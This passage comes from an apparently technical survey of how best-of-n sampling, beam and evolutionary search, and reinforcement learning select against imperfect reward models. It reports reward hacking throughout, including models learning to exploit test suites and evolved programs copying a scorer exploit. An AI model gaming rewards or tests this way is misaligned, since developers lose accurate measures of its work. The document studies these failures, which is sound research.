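When $n$ is large, the group of answers with the wider spread of scores produces the top score. The highest of many normal draws lies some multiple of the standard deviation above the mean, and that multiple grows with the number of draws, from 2.25 for 50 to 4.86 for a million. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.7, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. With 50 of each, the top correct answer scores about $1 + 0.7 \times 2.25 = 2.6$ and the top wrong one about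 2.3. With a million of each, the top correct answer scores about 4.4 and the top wrong one about 4.9. The difference in means stays at 1, while the difference in standard deviations is multiplied by a growing number.

Yano and colleagues derive four patterns from this.

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% |
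| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins. The theorem behind the table also covers heavy-tailed scores and scores with an upper limit. In those cases, the group with more probability at the highest scores wins.

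To estimate where the second pattern turns, they approximate each group's top score by its mean plus $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations and set the two equal:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \log n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = \exp\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2\right]$$

When the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, $n^*$ is about 260. Reducing the difference in standard deviations to 0.2 raises $n^*$ to about 270,000, and reducing it to 0.1 raises $n^*$ to about $5 \times 10^{21}$, far beyond any sampling budget. A small change in the reward model can therefore determine whether anyone sees a decline.

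In Yano and colleagues' simulations, $n^*$ agreed well with the observed peak. But it is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out $p$ and $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ overestimates the top score at practical sample sizes. In the example with a spread gap of 0.3, if half of all samples are correct, accuracy is 50% with one sample, about 77% with 16, 68% with 260 and 40% with 10,000. Accuracy peaks at around 15 samples, well before $n^*$.

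It comes that early because answers scoring about 2 are the most likely to be correct in this example. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones by almost four to one at that score, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones by more than two to one at a score of 4. Once $n$ is large enough that the winner usually scores well above 2, each further sample makes the winner less likely to be correct.

### What happens with real reward models

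Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from three sets of math problems and one set of programming problems. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of a standard benchmark. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the wider spread, which eventually makes the result worse as more answers are sampled.

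Overall accuracy still kept rising. The table shows results for four of the reward models, first over all problems and then over a subset where reward hacking occurs.

| Reward model | All problems: $n = 32$ | $n = 512$ | $n = 8{,}192$ | Hacked subset: $n = 32$ | $n = 512$ | $n = 8{,}192$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
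| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI, 8 billion | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

Some of the fall in the last columns comes from selecting the problems where more sampling hurts. Even so, a developer who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that 8,192 samples beat 32 and miss that the extra samples made the results much worse on some problems.

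The average still improves even though 71% of cases have the pattern for decline, because the pattern concerns the limit of very large $n$ and many of the turning points are too large to reach in practice. With the reported means and variances, the formula gives widely varying turning points. For grade-school math with the smallest Skywork model, $n^*$ is a few hundred. For harder math problems answered by an older language model and scored by a different Skywork model, it has more than 30 digits.

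Real scores also aren't quite normal. With one reward model, fewer than 5% of the wrong answers' score distributions passed a test for normality. Such tests can reject even small departures from normality when samples are large, but the formula depends on the far tail, where small departures matter most. The general picture of a race is therefore more reliable than any particular value of $n^*$.

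### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but the effect of data on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't follow a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one. Their model gives every possible response a true score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and may move the output distribution by at most $K$ nats. The average true score can then rise above the base distribution's by at most

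$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from $K$ is Mroueh's bound of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which holds even with a perfect scorer. The limit from $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2\rho M$ are relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. At best, the developer can find the top response among those $2\rho M$, which, if quality is normally distributed, is about $\sqrt{2\log(2\rho M)}$ standard deviations above the mean.

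The amount of selection, $K$, should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, $M$. If $K$ is well below $\log M$, the developer misses available improvements, and if it is well above, the data can't reliably guide the extra selection. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to $M$. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable with a scheme that compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. That scheme would support growth only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

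Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. It also fit well for larger proxies and when added noise flipped a third of the labels.

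A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact square-root form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

This changes how to interpret the 2022 results. The rise with the square root of KL divergence now looks like a general limit on selection from roughly normal scores, which any good proxy would follow at first. A developer can also move the peak by collecting more data, though this takes a lot of it.

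The theory only gives an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't explain why the true score falls. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true score, given the comparisons. A response that was never compared with another gets the average score. Selecting harder on this proxy can never lower the expected true score, because the selected response's proxy score equals its true score on average. Real reward models don't default to the average for unfamiliar responses. They extrapolate, sometimes to very high scores, and the search then finds those responses.

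### When a decline is certain, and when it can't happen

As $n$ grows without limit, best-of-$n$ returns only outputs from the very top of the proxy's ranking. If those outputs are worse than the ones it returned at some smaller $n$, the true result must eventually decline. If the proxy is a perfect checker, the result can't decline, because the chance of success is $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is correct, and this never falls as $n$ grows. An imperfect proxy can also be safe if good outputs dominate the top of its ranking. Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate then usually shrinks as a power of $n$ rather than exponentially, so an imperfect proxy can need many more samples without ever making the result worse.

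As the number of samples grows, the average true result of best-of-$n$ can change direction more than once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that rules this out for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but there are counterexamples. Suppose the bottom half of outputs in the proxy's ranking are useless, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are useless and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-$n$ then returns a good output 49% of the time with one sample, 92% with 7, about 6% with 500 and nearly always with 100,000. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Unless that condition holds, a developer who has seen accuracy rise and then fall can't rule out another rise, and one who has seen steady improvement can't rule out a later fall.

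Best-of-$n$ can still work well when $n$ is moderate. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen $n$ it is optimal by win rate, as long as the reward model usually orders pairs of ordinary outputs correctly. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the method's output to a reference response. The true result starts to get worse when $n$ is so large that the selected outputs are no longer ordinary. Softer selection rules are meant to remove the need to find the right $n$.

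A KL budget from one setting is a poor guide to another. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a legal reasoning model against a proxy that rewarded text for resembling good legal writing. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, at a logged KL divergence below 0.01 nats. Training software often logs KL divergence per token. If it did so here, the total for a 400-token answer would be about 3 nats. Even then, accuracy began to fall at a KL divergence where the 2022 curves were often still rising.

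The rise and fall in these results should carry over to frontier models better than the exact numbers. It has appeared with several kinds of proxy, training method and task, and its causes don't depend on a model being small. But most of the curves come from language models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the experiments used simulated preferences in place of people. A stronger model gives more correct answers, which delays the decline on easy problems, but its wrong answers may also be more convincing, which would put more of them at the top of the ranking. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

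## Does step-by-step search select harder than parallel sampling?

Best-of-$n$ compares answers only after all of them are complete. A step-by-step search scores unfinished answers, drops the weak ones early and uses its remaining budget on the others. It can select far harder than parallel sampling for the same amount of text, but unfinished answers are more difficult to score accurately than complete ones.

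The simplest version applies best-of-$m$ to one block of text at a time. The model writes $m$ versions of the next block, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. Beam search keeps several partial answers alive instead of one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, ran it on math problems as follows:

1. Sample $N$ first steps of a solution.
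2. Score each one with a step-level reward model, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer.
3. Keep the best $N/M$ and drop the rest.
4. Sample $M$ next steps from each survivor, which brings the total back to $N$, and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

Tree search generally stores the whole tree of partial answers, so it can return to a branch it left. It picks a promising partial answer, extends it by a step, scores the result and updates the values of the steps that led there. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known form, also devotes part of the search to branches it has rarely tried.

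In revision, the model writes a complete answer, reads it (sometimes with feedback from a test or a critic) and writes another. A verifier then picks the best answer in the chain. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise and found that it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it matters that a verifier chooses the final answer. When it did, revising narrowly beat drawing the same number of independent answers.

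### Why the selection compounds

Take the simplest version, with $k$ steps and $m$ continuations at each. If a continuation has probability $p$ given the text so far, best-of-$m$ picks it with probability at most $mp$, by the same argument as for whole outputs. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of its steps, so the factors of $m$ multiply:

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{k} m\,p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = m^k\,p(y)$$

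The search draws only $mk$ continuations, but it can make an answer up to $m^k$ times as likely, because every draw at the second step starts from the continuation chosen at the first.

KL divergence adds up over steps in the same way. Beirami and colleagues prove that selecting block by block gives a KL divergence of at most the average number of blocks times the best-of-$m$ value, $\log m - (m-1)/m$. For ten steps of best-of-ten, this bound is $10 \times 1.403$, or about 14 nats.

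| Method | Text written, in full answers | Selection strength (nats, at most) | Largest rise in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parallel samples | 10 | 1.4 | 10 times |
| 100 parallel samples | 100 | 3.6 | 100 times |
| Ten steps of best-of-ten (100 continuations) | 10 | 14.0 | 10 billion times |
| 3.4 million parallel samples | 3.4 million | 14.0 | 3.4 million times |

Developers already use settings like these. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports bounds for a method that selects among blocks of 16 tokens. The bound is 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block, 9.4 with 4, and 27.7 with 16. Matching the 27.7-nat bound with parallel sampling would take about 3 trillion replies. The largest best-of-$n$ experiment in the 2022 study of overoptimization reached about 10 nats.

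Beam search also compounds selection across steps, though more slowly than its total size suggests. Each surviving partial answer gets $M$ continuations, so after $k$ steps the chance that a given answer is in the final pool is at most $N M^{k-1}$ times its base probability. With $N = 256$, $M = 4$ and ten steps, that limit is about 67 million times the base probability, compared with 256 times for best-of-256, which generates the same amount of text.

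Step-by-step search can also raise the score much faster. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed parts, one per step. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten at every step raises the total by 15.4 times the standard deviation of one part. The standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{10}$ times that of one part, so the result is 4.9 standard deviations above the average total. Parallel sampling needs about a million complete answers to get that far. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the good and bad parts of a long output mostly average out, so complete outputs differ little in total score and selecting among them gains little.

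Step-by-step search weakens two of the reassurances about best-of-$n$. If disastrous replies have a total base probability of $10^{-12}$, the chance of getting one is at most one in a billion with the best of 1,000 samples, but the upper limit rises to one in a hundred with ten steps of best-of-ten.

The other concerns the magic string of 20 unlikely tokens, which the best of a million draws had almost no chance of matching. A search that draws a million candidates for each token in turn generates the same number of tokens, 20 million. If the scorer always ranks the string's next token first, this search produces the whole string 99.9% of the time.

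The advantage of step-by-step search depends mostly on that "if". A scorer that reacts only to the finished string can't guide the earlier steps, so the search has no advantage. The figures in the table are also upper limits. The search has little to choose from when the model would write nearly the same next step every time, and if the steps' scores are only loosely related to the final score, it selects hard for something other than the final score.

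### What the partial scores must get right

The ideal score for a partial output is the average final result the model would get by continuing from that point. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with this score, working step by step can take exponentially less computation than sampling complete outputs. In the paper's comparison, if the target makes each step at most twice as likely as the base model does, it can make a complete output of $H$ steps up to $2^H$ times as likely. But computing the ideal score is usually intractable, so developers train a model to approximate it, and that model's errors accumulate.

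In their example, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to produce random strings that contain no c. A step-by-step sampler picks each letter in proportion to its score. Suppose the score is correct except that it is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, the difference is too small to notice. In a string of 10,000, the sampler writes about 5,240 a's, while a correct sampler would write 5,000, give or take 50, so its outputs hardly overlap with the intended ones.

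A search that discards partial answers can also make errors it cannot undo. If a correct partial solution survives each cut 95% of the time, it survives ten cuts 60% of the time and forty cuts only 13% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking, in which the sampler sometimes erases its last step. This helps when the score registers a mistake one step late, which is too late to prevent it but in time to undo it. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, their method stops the damage from growing with the length of the answer.

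*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for beam search that ranks partial answers by the model's own probabilities. The main search term in its guarantee grows polynomially with the length of the answer, while the corresponding terms for best-of-$n$ can grow exponentially. But the guarantee relies on a strong assumption: at every length, the correct partial answer must be more probable than any other. Greedy decoding would also find such an answer if the token probabilities were known, and most problems for which people want search don't satisfy the assumption.

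### Beam search against parallel sampling

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-$n$ on 500 competition math problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and equal numbers of generated answers, up to 256. Beam search did clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Some of its solutions ended with repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, both signs that the search was exploiting the reward model.

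They also tried lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it did worse than the other methods at the same budget because the extra steps use up compute. An earlier reward model, trained on human labels of another model's solutions, was easy to exploit, even with best-of-$n$.

The results depended on problem difficulty. On easy problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-$n$ did not. Beam search stayed ahead of best-of-$n$ on medium and fairly hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest. Snell and colleagues explain that most of the reward model's judgements on easy problems are right, so harder selection mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems the language model rarely writes a correct solution unaided, so steering it step by step helps.

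*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found the same crossover with two 7-billion-parameter models. In one setting, beam search was more than 20 points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and was about 5 points behind at 32. In another setting, it fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. Beam search lost its lead even though it had the advantage of far more compute, since it wrote eight candidates per step for each solution it finished.

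Here the losses were larger on hard problems. With one type of verifier, beam search at 32 solutions trailed parallel sampling by 3 points on the easiest level of a math benchmark and by 24 on the hardest. This appears to contradict the earlier result because the two studies used different measures. Snell and colleagues counted how often the method's final pick was right, while Yu and colleagues counted how often at least one finished solution was right, which amounts to giving parallel sampling a perfect judge at the end. Variety raises the score on that second measure and pruning lowers it, especially when few partial solutions lead to a correct answer.

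Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of the failures they analyzed to selection, meaning that the search had produced partial solutions that could still succeed, but the verifier ranked them too low to be kept. In a separate test, they completed each partial solution once and used the same verifier to score the finished version. This improved selection in all four settings, by 1.7 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that judging partial solutions was a large part of the difficulty.

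A better scorer postpones the crossover. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a step-level reward model, keeping four beams instead of one raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points across three models. With perplexity, a measure of how unsurprising the model finds its own text, one model stayed flat and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. (These gains are over a single sample, so they don't show that beam search beats parallel sampling at equal cost.)

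Their theory assumes one correct candidate among $n$, a quality gap of $\Delta$ between it and the wrong ones, and random scoring error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the wrong candidates gets a lucky bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, which overtakes the gap when

$$n > 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the gap is twice the error, this happens at about 8 candidates, and if it is three times the error, at about 91. The formula shows how much a more accurate scorer helps, but not when search becomes worse than no search. As long as the correct candidate has the higher average score, picking the top scorer still beats picking at random. Losses like those with perplexity, if they are more than statistical noise, can occur only if the scorer tends to prefer wrong steps.

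Newer search methods also divide compute better. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate how high the best completions of each partial answer are likely to score, then spend the remaining budget on the most promising partial answers. They get higher rewards than best-of-$n$ with the same compute. These rewards come from the proxy, so the result confirms that the selection is stronger, which is useful only if the reward model stays accurate under that selection.

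### Evolutionary search moves the starting point

In all the step-by-step methods that build a single answer, the base distribution stays fixed, and the $m^k$ bound measures how far the search has moved from it. Evolutionary search gives the model new starting material in every round. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 math problems and describe this loop:

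1. Start with a few simple programs and an evaluator, which runs a program and returns a score.
2. Put some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt, together with advice from the user.
3. Have a language model write altered versions of them.
4. Score the new programs, keep the better ones and return to step 2.

Suppose a good program needs three ideas, and the model adds each one once in 1,000 attempts. If the three are independent, writing all of them at once takes about a billion attempts. If each idea raises the score by itself, step-by-step search can find them one after another in about 3,000. Reading a program that contains the first idea may also make the second more likely. The model's probability of writing the final program from the original task description therefore no longer limits the search. A bound still applies to the whole chain of programs, but each step starts from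 a different prompt, and many chains can lead to the same program.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program is a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. A thousand such programs could score a billion objects without the language model having to write any of them or assign them high probability. The base distribution limits which search procedures the model proposes, but no longer limits what they find. This is much closer to the old picture of an optimizer than choosing among a model's drafts is.

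FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The difference is not entirely due to better selection, because AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models, gives them more context, edits whole files instead of single functions, and can spend hours evaluating a program.

Georgiev and colleagues also varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 on one problem, averaging results over 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound much sooner but made more language model calls in total. The results were noisy but consistent with the idea that a call helps more when it can build on earlier results than when it runs in parallel with them. A model that cost 15 to 30 times less per token needed about twice as many calls and was cheaper overall, but on a harder problem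 it never found the most elaborate constructions.

### Evolution at equal cost

Papers on evolutionary search usually measure effort by the number of programs, which hides a large difference in tokens per program. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and keeps growing, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods, mostly to compare them with independent sampling at equal token counts. They removed programs that exploited the scorer. In one run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit because the loop had kept copying it.

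| Task | Price of one evolved program, in independent samples | Evolution's best score divided by sampling's, at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Planning data broadcasts | 5.8 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles into a square | 4.6 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling work for a language model server | 4.8 | 1.00 |

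Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and the three large wins were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues think a good program for this problem can be improved through many successive edits. Their margins are lower bounds, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and sampling had almost stopped.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reached a similar result by giving each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on 4 of 9 math problems. A simple sequential method did so on 6, even though it showed the model earlier programs picked at random from those that ran, regardless of score. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. On the Heilbronn problem, the sequential method did best and independent sampling worst, which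 supports the explanation that this task rewards building on earlier work. Rewriting one of the problems so that programs could search a larger class of functions helped every method more than changing the method did.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. On programs that control mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. However, the comparison counts proposals rather than tokens, so evolution may have had a larger token budget.

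The exponent in $m^k$ counts only the steps that lead to the winner, so compounding gives evolution a smaller advantage than a run of 100 or more rounds might suggest. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each and found that the winning program typically had a line of only 4 to 6 ancestors. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner, and about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

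## Is reinforcement learning the same selection, stored in the weights?

All the searches described so far leave the language model unchanged, so the next query starts from the same base distribution. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely on every later query. Its best-understood form selects outputs almost exactly as best-of-$n$ does. Actual training runs can take this selection further, and they can change behavior on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

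### What training with a KL penalty aims for

Developers who train against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p$ is the base distribution, $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give a short derivation of the answer. Define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to 1:

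$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(q^*(y)/p(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is largest when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the optimum. Statisticians call $q^*$ an exponential tilt of $p$, and its formula is the same as in the railway junction example, with $k = 1/\beta$.

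Suppose a model produces an exploit 0.1% of the time, and the exploit earns 1 more point of reward than anything else it writes. The tilt multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of exploits after training | Best-of-$n$ that gives the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 138 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | about 3,100 |
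| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% | about 13,000 |

The exploit appears in most replies once its reward advantage exceeds about $\beta \log(1/p)$, the KL penalty for producing it every time. Here $\log(1/p)$ is 6.9 nats, so this happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.145. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, a developer would see the exploit in one reply out of eight, and at 0.1 in nearly all.

By the same rule, the magic string with a base probability of $10^{-100}$ would take over at a $\beta$ of about 0.004. Training would still be very unlikely to find it, because RL learns only from outputs that the model produces. A 0.1% exploit appears about a thousand times in a million samples, and each time it earns a high reward it becomes more common. So RL, like best-of-$n$, mostly starts from exploits that the model already produces occasionally.

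### How close this is to best-of-n

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the reward for which best-of-$n$ is the optimum of KL-penalized training. If scores never tie, that reward is $\log u$, where $u$ is an output's rank, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. The tilt then multiplies each base probability by $e^{(n-1)\log u} = u^{n-1}$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula up to a constant.

Because of the logarithm, best-of-$n$ gives much less weight to differences near the top of the ranking. Moving from the median to the 99th percentile raises $\log u$ by 0.68, while going from there to the very top adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-$n$ more robust to reward hacking than ordinary RL, which uses the raw score. If a bug gives the exploit in the table an advantage of 10 points instead of 1, best-of-$n$ picks it just as often as before, but the share of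 exploits under the tilt at $\beta = 1$ rises from 0.27% to 96%.

With ordinary rewards the match is only approximate, but it is often good. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two distributions converge as the text gets longer, for a simplified model of text in which tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens. The key step, which holds generally, is that any method that stays within the same KL limit and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward must be within $\epsilon/\beta$ nats of the tilted distribution. Only the tilted distribution gets the most reward possible for a given KL, so a developer can't avoid an exploit by switching to another equally efficient method.

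Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the convergence to text in which each token depends on the ones before it. Both theorems concern the gap per token, so the total gap over a long text may not vanish. Both also need the number of samples to grow exponentially with length. Numerical checks are more informative about practical settings. Yang and colleagues tried random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs and found that the two methods never differed by more than 0.01 nats, for any $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats.

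All of this describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. In the 2022 experiments on overoptimization, RL moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for a similar gain.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can run best-of-$n$ during training and teach the model to produce the winner directly. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) adjust the weights to minimize the KL divergence from the model's outputs to the best-of-$n$ distribution. To the extent that this works, it cuts the compute for each query by a factor of $n$. On summarization and controlled text generation, their method came closer to best-of-$n$ than the other training methods they tried.

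BOND does something similar in small steps. Taking the best of $n$ samples from a model that already imitates best-of-$n$ is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ samples from the original model, so $M$ rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-$2^M$. Ten rounds give best-of-1,024, and twenty give roughly best-of-1,000,000, or about 12.9 nats. In the practical version, the model learns from two samples per prompt drawn from a slowly updated copy of itself. Google DeepMind used this method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

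Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose $n$ or $\beta$ in advance, because the reward keeps rising during training. But if the reward model has an exploit near the top of its ranking, someone still has to decide when to stop, and they can't tell when from the proxy score.

Best-of-3,100 generates 3,100 drafts for every reply. Once training has stored the same selection in the weights, each reply takes only one draft, and nobody can undo the selection by lowering $n$. Best-of-$n$ can make a reply at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model, but this limit no longer holds strictly after training, because the trained network only approximates the best-of-$n$ distribution.

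### Three ways training goes further

Some developers who train against verifiers use a very small KL penalty or none. Suppose a coding model passes a test suite with an honest program in 1% of attempts and with an exploit in 0.1%. Choosing at random among the programs that pass yields an exploit one time in eleven, and a tilt with a very small $\beta$ gives nearly the same ratio. With $\beta$ at exactly zero, the objective no longer favors that ratio, because a model that always writes honest programs and a model that always exploits the tests both score 100%. Which one results depends on the details of training. Training may favor an exploit that works on every task, since every task reinforces it, while an honest solution has to be worked out for each task.

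Updating the reference model has a similar effect, even if the penalty stays in place. If each round of training uses the previous round's result as its reference, the tilts multiply. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ give

$$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/1} \cdots e^{r(y)/1} = p(y)\,e^{10\,r(y)}$$

before rescaling, which is one round at $\beta = 0.1$. The exploit in the table goes from 0.1% to 0.27% in the first round, passes half of all outputs in the seventh and reaches 96% in the tenth. No single round moves the model more than 0.125 nats from its current reference, yet the total distance from the original model is 6.4 nats. A developer who logs only the distance to the latest reference would see nothing alarming.

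*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in image generators. A reference that follows the model too closely lets the model drift and can make reward hacking worse. The paper's method keeps the moving reference but adds a second penalty for drifting from the fixed, pretrained model.

The third difference is that a change in the weights can affect any query, while best-of-$n$ on one query has no effect on the next. The tilt formula doesn't capture this because it treats each prompt separately. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment with an exploitable test and then measured how often they exploited tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside that training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rate rose from 3% to 38%, though some of that rise may come from an earlier stage in which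 the models learned from written examples. The effect of RL is clearer for Qwen3-8B, whose rate was still 3% after the examples and reached 17% after RL. The exploits on HumanEval also worked differently from the ones in training, so the models had not just memorized those exploits.

### Training on a single problem

RL can also run at test time. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on one problem, such as making a particular GPU program faster. The run has 50 steps with 512 attempts each, costs around $500 and returns the best solution found.

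Ordinary RL would suit this badly because it raises the average reward. If the record for a program is 2,000 microseconds, an attempt that takes 1,900 is a discovery, but it earns almost the same reward as one that ties the record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore weight each attempt in proportion to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is its reward. As $\tau$ shrinks, the objective moves from the average toward the maximum. A very small $\tau$ makes early training unstable, so they adjust $\tau$ to limit how far each reweighted distribution of attempts departs from the current model's, and they keep a KL penalty toward the starting model. They also reuse earlier solutions as starting points, judging each by the best result it has led to rather than the average.

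The method therefore tilts the model's outputs by changing its weights, and it also moves its starting point as evolutionary search does. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write, "We do not care about the average performance." On one kernel-writing task, the method produced a kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a math problem posed by Erdős, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

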